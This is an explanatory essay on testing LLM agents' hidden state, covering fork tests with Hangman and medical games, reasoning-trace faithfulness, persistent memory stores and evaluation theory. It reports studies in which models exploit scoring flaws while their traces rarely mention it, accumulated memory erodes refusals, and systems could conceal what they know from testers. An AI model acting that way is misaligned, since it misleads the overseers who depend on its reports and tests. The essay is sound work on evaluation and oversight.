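Baldelli and colleagues did this by forking the game. They tested two sizes each of two open-weight model families, GPT-OSS and Qwen3, with 50 games for each combination of model, task and type of memory. Each game went as follows:

1. A simple program explains the rules and asks the model to choose a secret word.
2. The program guesses letters until the fourth turn.
3. The researchers fork the conversation. In one branch, they ask the model to reveal its word.
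4. They assemble five candidates, made up of the revealed word and four others that fit the board.
5. In a separate branch for each candidate, they ask whether it is the secret word, and the model must answer yes or no.

The model passes if it answers yes for the word it revealed and no for the other four. It fails if it has already disclosed the word in the transcript.

In the second task, the model plays a patient with a hidden condition, and the program asks about symptoms. After four turns, the researchers fork the conversation and ask about five conditions that fit the answers.

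| What the agent carries forward | Hangman, range over four models | Medical task, range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Transcript and one of four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes that the model updates when it chooses | 6–92% | 10–68% |
| Private notes that it rewrites after every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

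A model that guesses can also pass occasionally. If it independently says yes to each candidate with 20% probability, it passes 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 8% of the time. The best plain model in Hangman passed six of 50 games (12%), which isn't clearly better than guessing.

The four memory systems had a place to store the word but didn't store it, because they are designed to extract facts from the conversation and the word had never appeared there. In one game, for example, Mem0 recorded that the user wanted to guess the letter "h" and that the game allowed six lives. A store like this adds little to the agent's state because, as with most caches, the software could largely rebuild it from the transcript.

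Private notes worked best when the software made the model revise them after every turn. In that design, a separate call to the model receives the notes, the conversation and the reasoning behind the latest reply, then rewrites the notes. When the model could choose whether to take notes, it often didn't record what it needed. The notes were usually under 100 tokens long, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning. Predicting this agent's answers requires only the secret word from that reasoning, so most of the retained trace is not part of the minimal state.

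The timing of the fork made little difference. In Hangman games with GPT-OSS 120B, when the fork came at turn 2, 4, 6 or 8, the plain model passed 8–18% of games and the version that rewrote its notes every turn passed 96–98%.

### The medical results are harder to interpret

A low score in the medical task can mean that the agent lost its secret or that it revealed it. The smaller Qwen3 model often named its condition in the transcript, which counts as a failure even if it then stuck to that condition. This probably explains why it passed only 16% of games with its full reasoning and 18% with notes that it rewrote after every turn.

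The 50% in the table is also surprising. GPT-OSS 120B with Mem0 passed 25 of 50 games, although Mem0 isn't designed to store a condition that the model hasn't revealed. The same model without a memory system passed 26%, which is also well above guessing. Baldelli and colleagues say that the memory systems did no better than plain models, but their own figure for GPT-OSS 120B with Mem0 doesn't fit this.

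A likely explanation is that the model kept choosing the same disease. In a separate analysis of the secrets, Baldelli and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 120B strongly preferred sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. If the model picks sarcoidosis again in every branch, it passes without having stored anything, much like the agent that always plays "planet". But a strong preference isn't enough to ensure a pass. The same model also favoured the word "planet" in Hangman, yet without memory it passed only 12% of those games, mainly because it also said yes to other candidates.

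The failures also varied between models. When GPT-OSS 20B had no stored secret, it usually rejected all five candidates, including the one it had just revealed in another branch. In Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B more often accepted several. A yes to the single question "Is the word 'planet'?" was therefore very weak evidence that the word was "planet", though someone who saw only that answer might reasonably believe it.

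### What a pass establishes

An agent that passes has answered as if from one fixed state at the moment of the fork, so the tester can expect its next answers to fit the word it revealed. But five candidates are a small sample. An agent that accepts its own word and one in ten other words would still pass about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Testers can make the test stricter by adding more branches, which takes little extra work in a game this short.

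Passing the test doesn't show where the agent stores the word. The agent could keep it in private notes, in retained reasoning or in the weights, or could derive it from the opening message each time. In Kalman's terms, these are different realisations of the same behaviour, and no test of a single game can distinguish them.

A tester can learn more by comparing games. Suppose two games have the same system prompt and transcript, with six blanks on the board, but every fork of the first gives "planet" and every fork of the second gives "puzzle". The agent must be carrying something besides the shared text, since otherwise it would be in the same state in both games. If all games with that transcript give "planet", the tester can't tell whether the agent stored the word or derived it from the text. They also have less need to, because they can predict the word without knowing anything about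 the agent's memory.

The test also doesn't show how long the agent has had its word. Suppose an agent uses a fixed rule to pick a new word after each turn from those that still fit the board. All branches at turn 4 start from the same transcript, so they produce the same word and the agent passes, even though it had a different word at turn 3. Forking the same game at both turns and comparing the revealed words would expose this. A tester who wants to predict the next reply needs only the latest word, but a medical student would want to know if the patient's disease had changed halfway through the examination.

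### Asking an agent about its own state

The fork test relies on what the agent says about itself, and a self-report is an output like any other. Baldelli and colleagues illustrate the problem with short games they played with three commercial chatbots in November 2025. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, said it was thinking of a secret word, and then that the word had no "A". When they asked it to be honest about whether the word was written down anywhere, it said it had no word. The most likely reason for the reversal is that the question had changed. The new question also invited an admission, so the second answer isn't strong evidence by itself either. But according to OpenAI's documentation, models of that generation don't carry reasoning over from earlier turns by default, which makes the second answer more credible.

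Forks make self-reports more useful by showing whether they agree with one another, but agreement doesn't show that the reports are true. An agent whose notes contain "planet" could report "puzzle" as its word in every branch and still pass this consistency check.

A tester can compare an agent's actions instead of relying on its self-reports. Suppose an agent is selling a used van and has privately set a minimum price. The tester forks the negotiation and offers a different price in each branch. If the agent accepts £9,000 in one branch but refuses £9,500 in another, it isn't following a single fixed minimum. If it accepts every offer from £9,200 upwards and refuses every lower one, the tester can predict its response to the next offer, whatever it claims its minimum is. If the agent's decisions are partly random, the tester needs to run each branch repeatedly.

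### A visible trace as an extra output

A tester who can read the reasoning trace has another output to work with. In a linear system, adding a measurement adds rows to the observability matrix, so its rank can rise but never fall. Likewise, for any agent, two states that can be distinguished from the replies alone can still be distinguished from the replies and traces together. How much a trace helps depends on what it leaves out.

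*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and others at Anthropic, tested whether reasoning traces mention what influenced a model's answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The experiment shows that a fluent, detailed trace can omit what decided the answer, though these models are now old and newer ones may mention hints more or less often.

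Such omissions are possible because a model does a lot of computation for each token, and only the chosen token appears in the trace. It can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it. A calculation with 20 steps is harder to leave out, because the model usually has to write down intermediate results to use them later. Traces are therefore likely to be more complete for difficult plans than for simple preferences such as "ask before paying more than £5,000".

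Even a trace that omits a lot can improve prediction. Suppose one assistant in ten has a hidden note to favour a certain supplier, and the others recommend the same supplier because it is the cheapest, so their replies look alike. Assistants with the note mention it in 25% of their traces, and the others never mention such a note. A tester who sees one mention knows that the note exists and can predict that the assistant will still recommend this supplier when its prices go up. If the first trace doesn't mention the note, the probability that the assistant has one falls only from 10% to 7.7%.

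The value of extra traces depends on how omissions are distributed across assistants, as well as how common they are. If each trace has an independent 25% chance of mentioning the note, ten traces from ten forks that don't mention it reduce the probability to about 0.6%. But an average of 25% could also mean that a quarter of the assistants always mention the note and the rest never do. In that case, ten traces without a mention would leave the probability at 7.7%, the same as after one. In another experiment by the same Anthropic researchers, models learned to exploit a flaw in the way they were scored and did so almost every time, but in most of the test environments fewer than 2% of their traces mentioned the exploit.

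Users of commercial models usually see less than the full trace. OpenAI offers summaries of the reasoning but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic's summaries come from a different model, and the newer Claude models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. If a summary doesn't mention a note, the tester can't tell whether the note was missing from the reasoning or only from the summary. Asking the model to include its reasoning in the reply may not help, because several Claude models may refuse. OpenAI does report the number of reasoning tokens, which is a small extra output. An assistant that uses 2,000 tokens on a £6,000 invoice and 200 on a £4,000 one may have a rule about large payments, which the tester could then investigate.

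A trace can also be informative about the present and still lead to a wrong prediction. When Baldelli and colleagues played against Gemini 3, its visible reasoning summary gave the secret word as "GALAXY" at the first turn. A reader would have expected Gemini to answer yes to "Is there an 'A'?", but it said no, and its new summary gave the word as "JUNGLE". The first summary may have been accurate, but Gemini evidently hadn't kept the same word for the next turn.

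## Memory that persists across sessions

Gemini lost its secret word between one turn and the next. Stored memory can preserve such a word for months, because the software keeps it outside the context window and can load it into a later conversation. The software stored Copy A's note about invoices this way.

### How agents write, condense and retrieve notes

An agent's memory can be as simple as a folder of text files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* explains that the service adds a system prompt instruction telling Claude to check its memory folder before doing anything else and to record its progress as it works. Claude first receives a list of files, then opens the ones it needs. It can also edit, rename and delete files.

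In that version, the developer holds the files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a hosted version, in which Anthropic stores the notes. Each memory store holds up to 10,000 notes, and an agent can use up to eight stores in a session. Once a store is full, the agent can edit old notes but can't add new ones.

Google offers a more automatic system. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank*, a language model extracts facts from a conversation and combines them with those already stored. In later conversations, the agent retrieves either everything stored about the user or only the facts most similar to the current conversation. Developers can give a fact an expiry date, after which the service deletes it.

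ChatGPT originally saved notes only during conversations, often because the user had asked it to. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, describes a background process that builds memory from many conversations and revises it as time passes. In one example, it rewrites a planned trip to Singapore as a past trip once July is over. The state changes even if the user sends nothing, so a tester has to treat the date as an input.

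Deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily reset the agent either. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that a saved memory can survive the deletion of the chat it came from. To remove the information completely, the user has to delete both the memory and the chat, and remove the information from any stored files or connected apps.

### A note that most questions don't reach

We can write the state of such an agent as a pair (c, m), where c is the context and m is the store. Three rules then describe one step:

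r(t) = R(m(t), c(t), u(t))

y(t) ~ π( · | c(t), r(t), u(t))

m(t+1) = W(m(t), c(t), u(t), y(t))

R selects some notes, r, from the store. The model π draws its reply y from a distribution that depends on the context, the selected notes and the new message u, but not on the rest of the store. W updates the store. The software also adds the message, the selected notes and the reply to the context.

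Suppose R selects the two notes most similar to the message. Copy A has the four notes below, and copy B has all but the first. The numbers are similarity scores from 0 to 1.

| Note | "What's on my calendar?" | "Pay this £6,000 invoice" |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices above £5,000 need a manager's approval | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| The weekly meeting is on Tuesday | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| The user likes short replies | 0.31 | 0.22 |
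| The printer is on the second floor | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The calendar question retrieves the notes about the meeting and short replies from both stores. The model therefore receives the same text in both cases, and its replies have the same probabilities. If the tester initially thought there was a 10% chance that the assistant had an approval rule, a thousand such questions would leave that estimate at exactly 10%. The invoice retrieves the approval rule from A's store but not from B's, so one message reveals the difference.

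Even a question that matches a note can fail to retrieve it. If A later stores two more notes about invoices, with scores of 0.85 and 0.83, A retrieves those two and the approval rule doesn't reach the model. A then pays the £6,000 invoice, although nobody has changed or deleted the rule. A question about managers' approval might still retrieve it. The tester can't examine the notes one at a time, because each note's effect depends on which other notes are stored.

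If each message retrieves five notes, a tester needs at least 2,000 messages to retrieve every note in a full store of 10,000. Retrieving them is still much easier than opening a combination lock, because a message only has to be similar to a note, not identical. A tester who covers all the likely topics will probably retrieve most of the notes, but one who doesn't know that the assistant handles invoices may never ask about them.

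An agent that opens files for itself receives the list of files in its context at the start of every task, so a file named "invoice approvals" might affect its replies on other subjects. But Anthropic recommends a list that goes only two folders deep and expects long files to appear shortened, so the agent may miss a note until it looks further. In the hosted version, the session record shows when the agent reads or writes a file. A tester with access to that record has an extra output, which may distinguish two agents that give the same reply.

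### Tests that write to the store

The update rule W also applies to the tester's messages. If a tester asks ten questions about large payments, the agent may record that this user worries about them and handle the next invoice more cautiously. The tester could then mistake caution caused by the test for caution the agent already had.

Starting a new chat for each question doesn't solve this problem. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tested whether agents keep an identity installed in their memory. Each agent went through 32 fresh conversations in a fixed order, with one persistent state shared across them. Some of the conversations were meant to change that state. The paper acknowledges that fresh conversations prevent dialogue from carrying over but don't remove changes in the stored state or effects of the order. A follow-up experiment restored the initial state before every answer.

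Operators can freeze the store instead. Anthropic lets them attach it as read-only, so the agent's attempts to write fail. However, the agent's system prompt includes its access type, so an agent with a frozen store isn't in quite the same state as the deployed one. The difference may hardly affect the answer to a question about an invoice. It matters more in a long task, where the agent would normally write down an intermediate result and read it later.

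ChatGPT users can do something similar with a temporary chat, which can use existing memories but doesn't create or update any. This gives them a partial substitute for a fork, because they can test the same stored memory with many questions. They have to choose the personalised setting first, since the other setting ignores their memories. They should also finish quickly, because the background process may revise the memory between chats.

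Other people may also write to the store. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* explains that this workplace assistant shares what it learns in public channels with the whole workspace. A colleague's message could therefore change a reply the tester gets later. The tester may not know what the colleague wrote, and so may be unable to subtract its effect, as Kalman's tester could for every input.

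### Summaries that merge histories

*How to build AI agents with long-term memory using Vertex AI*, a tutorial for Google's service, gives an example of merging. A user first says they always have fruity ice cream, and later says they had vanilla. The service combines the two statements so the memory reflects the most recent one. Another user, who has liked vanilla all along, could end up with an identical memory. If the original conversations are no longer available to the agent, a tester cannot tell the two histories apart by questioning it later. Moore's machine loses information about its starting state in the same way when one input takes two states to the same next state.

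The two users' agents are now in the same state, so a tester can still predict that both users will probably be offered vanilla. The summary may be wrong, since having vanilla once doesn't mean someone's taste has changed, but the agent will act on the summary anyway.

An investigator who has to explain an old payment may still find the lost history in the operator's records. Anthropic keeps each version of a note for at least 30 days unless somebody deletes the whole store. It keeps recent versions longer if the note is still in use.

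Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process that reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, merges duplicate notes and replaces outdated ones. The process writes the result to a new store and leaves the old one unchanged. An operator can therefore attach each store to a copy of the agent, send both copies the same messages and see whether these edits changed the agent's behaviour.

That comparison is more useful for prediction than a measure of how much the text has changed. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that repeated summarising makes memory drift away from the facts, and measures the drift as the distance between numerical codes for the current memory and a reference record. But a summary could drop the words "for new suppliers only" from a rule and still have nearly the same code. The agent would then start asking for approval on every supplier's invoices.

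### Fresh agents, forks and deployed agents

The same questions can therefore give different results depending on which copy of the agent receives them.

| Agent under test | Store at the start | State the results describe |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh agent | Empty, or filled by the tester | A new user's agent, or one with those notes |
| Fork of a deployed agent | A copy of the deployed store | The deployed agent when the tester copied it |
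| The deployed agent itself | Its own | The agent as it changes during the test |

Testing a fresh agent shows how the model, system prompt and tools behave before the agent has learned anything. A company can use these tests to compare two products or to check what customers will get on their first day. The tests can't reveal anything about copy A's note, however many questions the company asks. The company can also give a fresh agent a realistic series of tasks and watch its memory develop, but a different series might produce different memories.

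A fork is the best choice for predicting what a particular deployed agent will do next, provided the copy is complete. Anthropic's conversation fork doesn't copy the files, so if one branch edits a file, the change appears in any session working in the same folder. To copy a hosted memory store, the operator can read out every note and write it to a new store. The new store should have the same name and description, because these appear in the system prompt.

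Testing the deployed agent avoids errors from copying it, but the agent may save notes in response to the tester's questions, and any payments it makes are real. The results are more useful for predicting what the agent will do after the test, when its state includes those notes, than what it would have done without the test.

One fork also represents only one user's store. If a company with 100,000 users tests 300 randomly chosen forks and finds no problem, about 1% of stores, or 1,000 users, could still be affected.

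Results from a fork go out of date when the deployed agent takes new notes or the operator changes the software. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 50–200 sessions, points out that other benchmarks assume a fixed memory system. In practice, operators replace the model, clear the memory or move it to another system. Replacing the model leaves every note in place but changes π, so the agent may use the same notes differently.

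### How much accumulated memory changes behaviour

Memory can help an agent perform better. *MedEvoEval* (2026) gave a simulated doctor the same 500 patient records four times, in the same order. The agent had no memory on the first pass, then started with an empty store and kept adding to it over the other three. Its strict score rose from 0.092 without memory to 0.136, 0.276 and 0.342 with it.

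The largest rise came when the agent saw the records a second time with memory, so it may have remembered some of the cases. On 200 new cases, however, the agent with the mature store still needed fewer turns and scored higher overall than the one without memory. That agent kept writing notes during the test, so the result does not isolate the effect of the store it began with.

Memory can also weaken safeguards. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested how a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B responded to harmful instructions before and after it had accumulated strategies from its own work. Although the model's weights stayed the same, its refusal rate fell by 45%, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another experiment, safety stayed stable for many rounds and then collapsed at round 60. A tester who forked that agent at round 50 would have measured its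 safety correctly at that point but badly mispredicted its safety at round 61.

The effect varies between models. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also found that accumulated experience weakened refusals, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed comparatively little in one of its tests. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), unsafe responses became much less common when researchers removed the memory. They had written that memory themselves to represent the result of earlier experience, so the experiment shows that such notes can make unsafe responses more common but doesn't measure how often agents accumulate them.

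Over a long run of ordinary work, it is hard to separate the effect of memory from the effect of changes in the work. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gave agents with and without memory the same emails in the same order. The agent without memory consistently committed fewer safety violations. But the number of violations also depended on which emails arrived when, so the researchers saved the memory at several points and asked each saved version the same questions. The saved versions are in effect forks of one agent taken at different times, and differences between their answers can't come from the questions.

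Undoing a visible change to an agent may not restore its old behaviour, because memories formed in the meantime may remain. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let the agent accumulate 50 memory items, and then restored the original description. The agent's behaviour stayed nearly as far from the original as it had been before the restoration. This was a single run, and the researchers say only that the result is consistent with leftover memory. In this setup, the description and the memory make up the whole state, so if the researchers also cleared the memory, the model would receive exactly the same text as in an agent they had never edited. Any remaining difference in behaviour could come only from random sampling.

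*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how notes affect actions. The study tested whether notes about a user's private life affect the settings an agent chooses for work tasks. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. The agent should choose a comprehensive check before the merge rather than a quick one.

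Dabas and colleagues tested eight models on 105 scenarios like this. Each model did each task five times with no memories, five times with neutral memories and five times with memories of a trait such as impatience or thrift. They measured the share of critical settings that became worse than they were without memories. Each model's average was between 5% and 12% with neutral memories, and between 38% and 83% with trait memories. The neutral condition shows that the kind of memory caused most of the change, rather than the extra text in the context.

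The study shows that irrelevant notes can change an agent's actions, but these rates don't apply to everyday use. A language model had rewritten the scenarios over four attempts to make the effect as large as possible, and people then checked that they were realistic. The notes also shared words such as "quick" with the work tasks. When Dabas and colleagues swapped notes between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4. Some of these models are no longer current.

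It also corrects the invoice example, where a note affected only replies on its own subject. In the main experiment, every note was in the system prompt, so no retrieval step hid any of them, and notes about novels affected catalogue merges. A tester may therefore learn about a note from a task that seems unrelated to it, but each note can also affect many more tasks, so the tester has more behaviour to predict.

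### What reading the store adds

Reading the memory store can replace thousands of questions, because a reader finds the approval rule whether or not any message would make the agent retrieve it. But not everyone can read the whole store. ChatGPT users see a summary, which OpenAI says may leave out details, and the sources listed under a reply may not show everything that shaped it, while an operator who uses Anthropic's hosted stores can read every note in full.

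Someone who has read the store knows m, but still has to find out how the software selects notes and how the model uses them. Checking the selection can be simple. Google's service retrieves notes through a separate call, so an operator can check which notes a message would bring up without running the agent. In the example with two extra notes about invoices, this check would show that the approval rule came third and never reached the model.

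It is harder to predict how the model will use a note. Someone who read that a user skims novels would be unlikely to predict that the model would check a catalogue poorly. The wording of a stored note can also mislead the model. Dabas and colleagues found that three common memory systems often dropped the personal context when storing a preference, making it look like a general instruction. A reader might guess from the wording that the preference was only about novels, while the model applied it everywhere.

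They also tried to predict from tools' descriptions which ones were vulnerable. Their scanner flagged 608 of 6,062 real tools, or 10%. They then tested samples of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools with specially written memories, and caused harmful changes in 42 of the flagged tools and three of the unflagged ones. A tester can therefore use descriptions to decide which tools to examine. The researchers designed their memories to cause problems, though, so a tester can't conclude from a description that a particular user's notes will cause one.

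To find out what a note does, a tester can make two forks of the agent, delete the note from one and give both the same tasks. If the agent's replies vary randomly, the tester needs to repeat each task. Testing 300 notes takes 300 comparisons per task, but notes can also affect behaviour in combination, and 300 notes form 44,850 pairs. A tester would probably start with the notes that mention money, permissions or exceptions.

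### Where to draw the boundary

Two recent papers on evaluation discuss what to count as the system under test. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves theorems about what an evaluator can establish, and lets each study define the system. It can be the bare model, or the deployed system with its prompt template, software and tools. The theory describes both the evaluator and the AI system by the groups of inputs each can't tell apart.

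Mahran's worked example has 20 solutions to a problem. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. A judge who reads only the final answer sorts the solutions into ten pairs. The AI system has to send back a solution that the judge can't distinguish from the one it received. If the system also reads the reasoning, it can reply as though it had read only the answer, and the judge can't detect the difference. But if it mistakes every 8 for a 3, it must reply the same way to both, and the judge will see that one reply is wrong.

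Mahran concludes from this that behavioural tests can show that a system draws a distinction, but can't show that it lacks one unless the system cooperates. A test can reveal the approval rule if the agent acts on it. But an agent that pays the invoice may have no such rule, or may have one and behave exactly as if it didn't.

The theory assumes that the same input always gets the same reply. Mahran treats any random seed as part of the input, and a fixed cache or retrieval index as part of the agent. The theory excludes a cache that changes between questions, because such a cache is state. An agent with a frozen memory store therefore satisfies the assumption if the tester also restores its context before each question, but the theory does not cover the same agent with a writable store.

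Memory doesn't remove the limit on what tests can show, because an agent can ignore its memory and behave like one of Mahran's perfect concealers. But memory does remove the guarantee of catching a system that can't tell 3 from 8. Such a system could count the questions, answering "3" to the first and "8" to the second, and it would pass if the tester happened to ask in that order. If the tester reset it before each question, it would answer "3" both times and get one wrong. Without resets, a pass proves nothing unless the tester varies the order and repeats the test.

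Mahran also shows the value of adding an output that the system can't influence, such as a log it can't write to. For an agent with files, this could be the operator's record of which files it opened. If two assistants both reply "Paid", but the record shows that only one read the approval rule first, the tester can distinguish them and investigate further.

Cherep and colleagues argue that testers should study an agent in its environment, rather than a model alone, and change one feature of that environment at a time. Cherep, Singh, Maes and others had already done this with shopping agents by altering web pages before they reached the agent. Because they controlled the prices, ratings and user profiles, they could tell which of these had changed a purchase.

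The same approach works if we count the store as part of the environment. The tester changes one note, keeps everything else the same and compares the agent's actions, much as Dabas and colleagues did with whole sets of notes. Such tests cover the system that customers use, including its memory, but Cherep and colleagues offer no theorem about what they might miss.

An agent with a writable store also changes slightly each time it writes a note. Monthly retests could miss a sudden change like the one at round 60. An operator who can see the store's version history could instead retest a fork of the agent whenever a new note mentions payments, before the deployed agent handles its next invoice.
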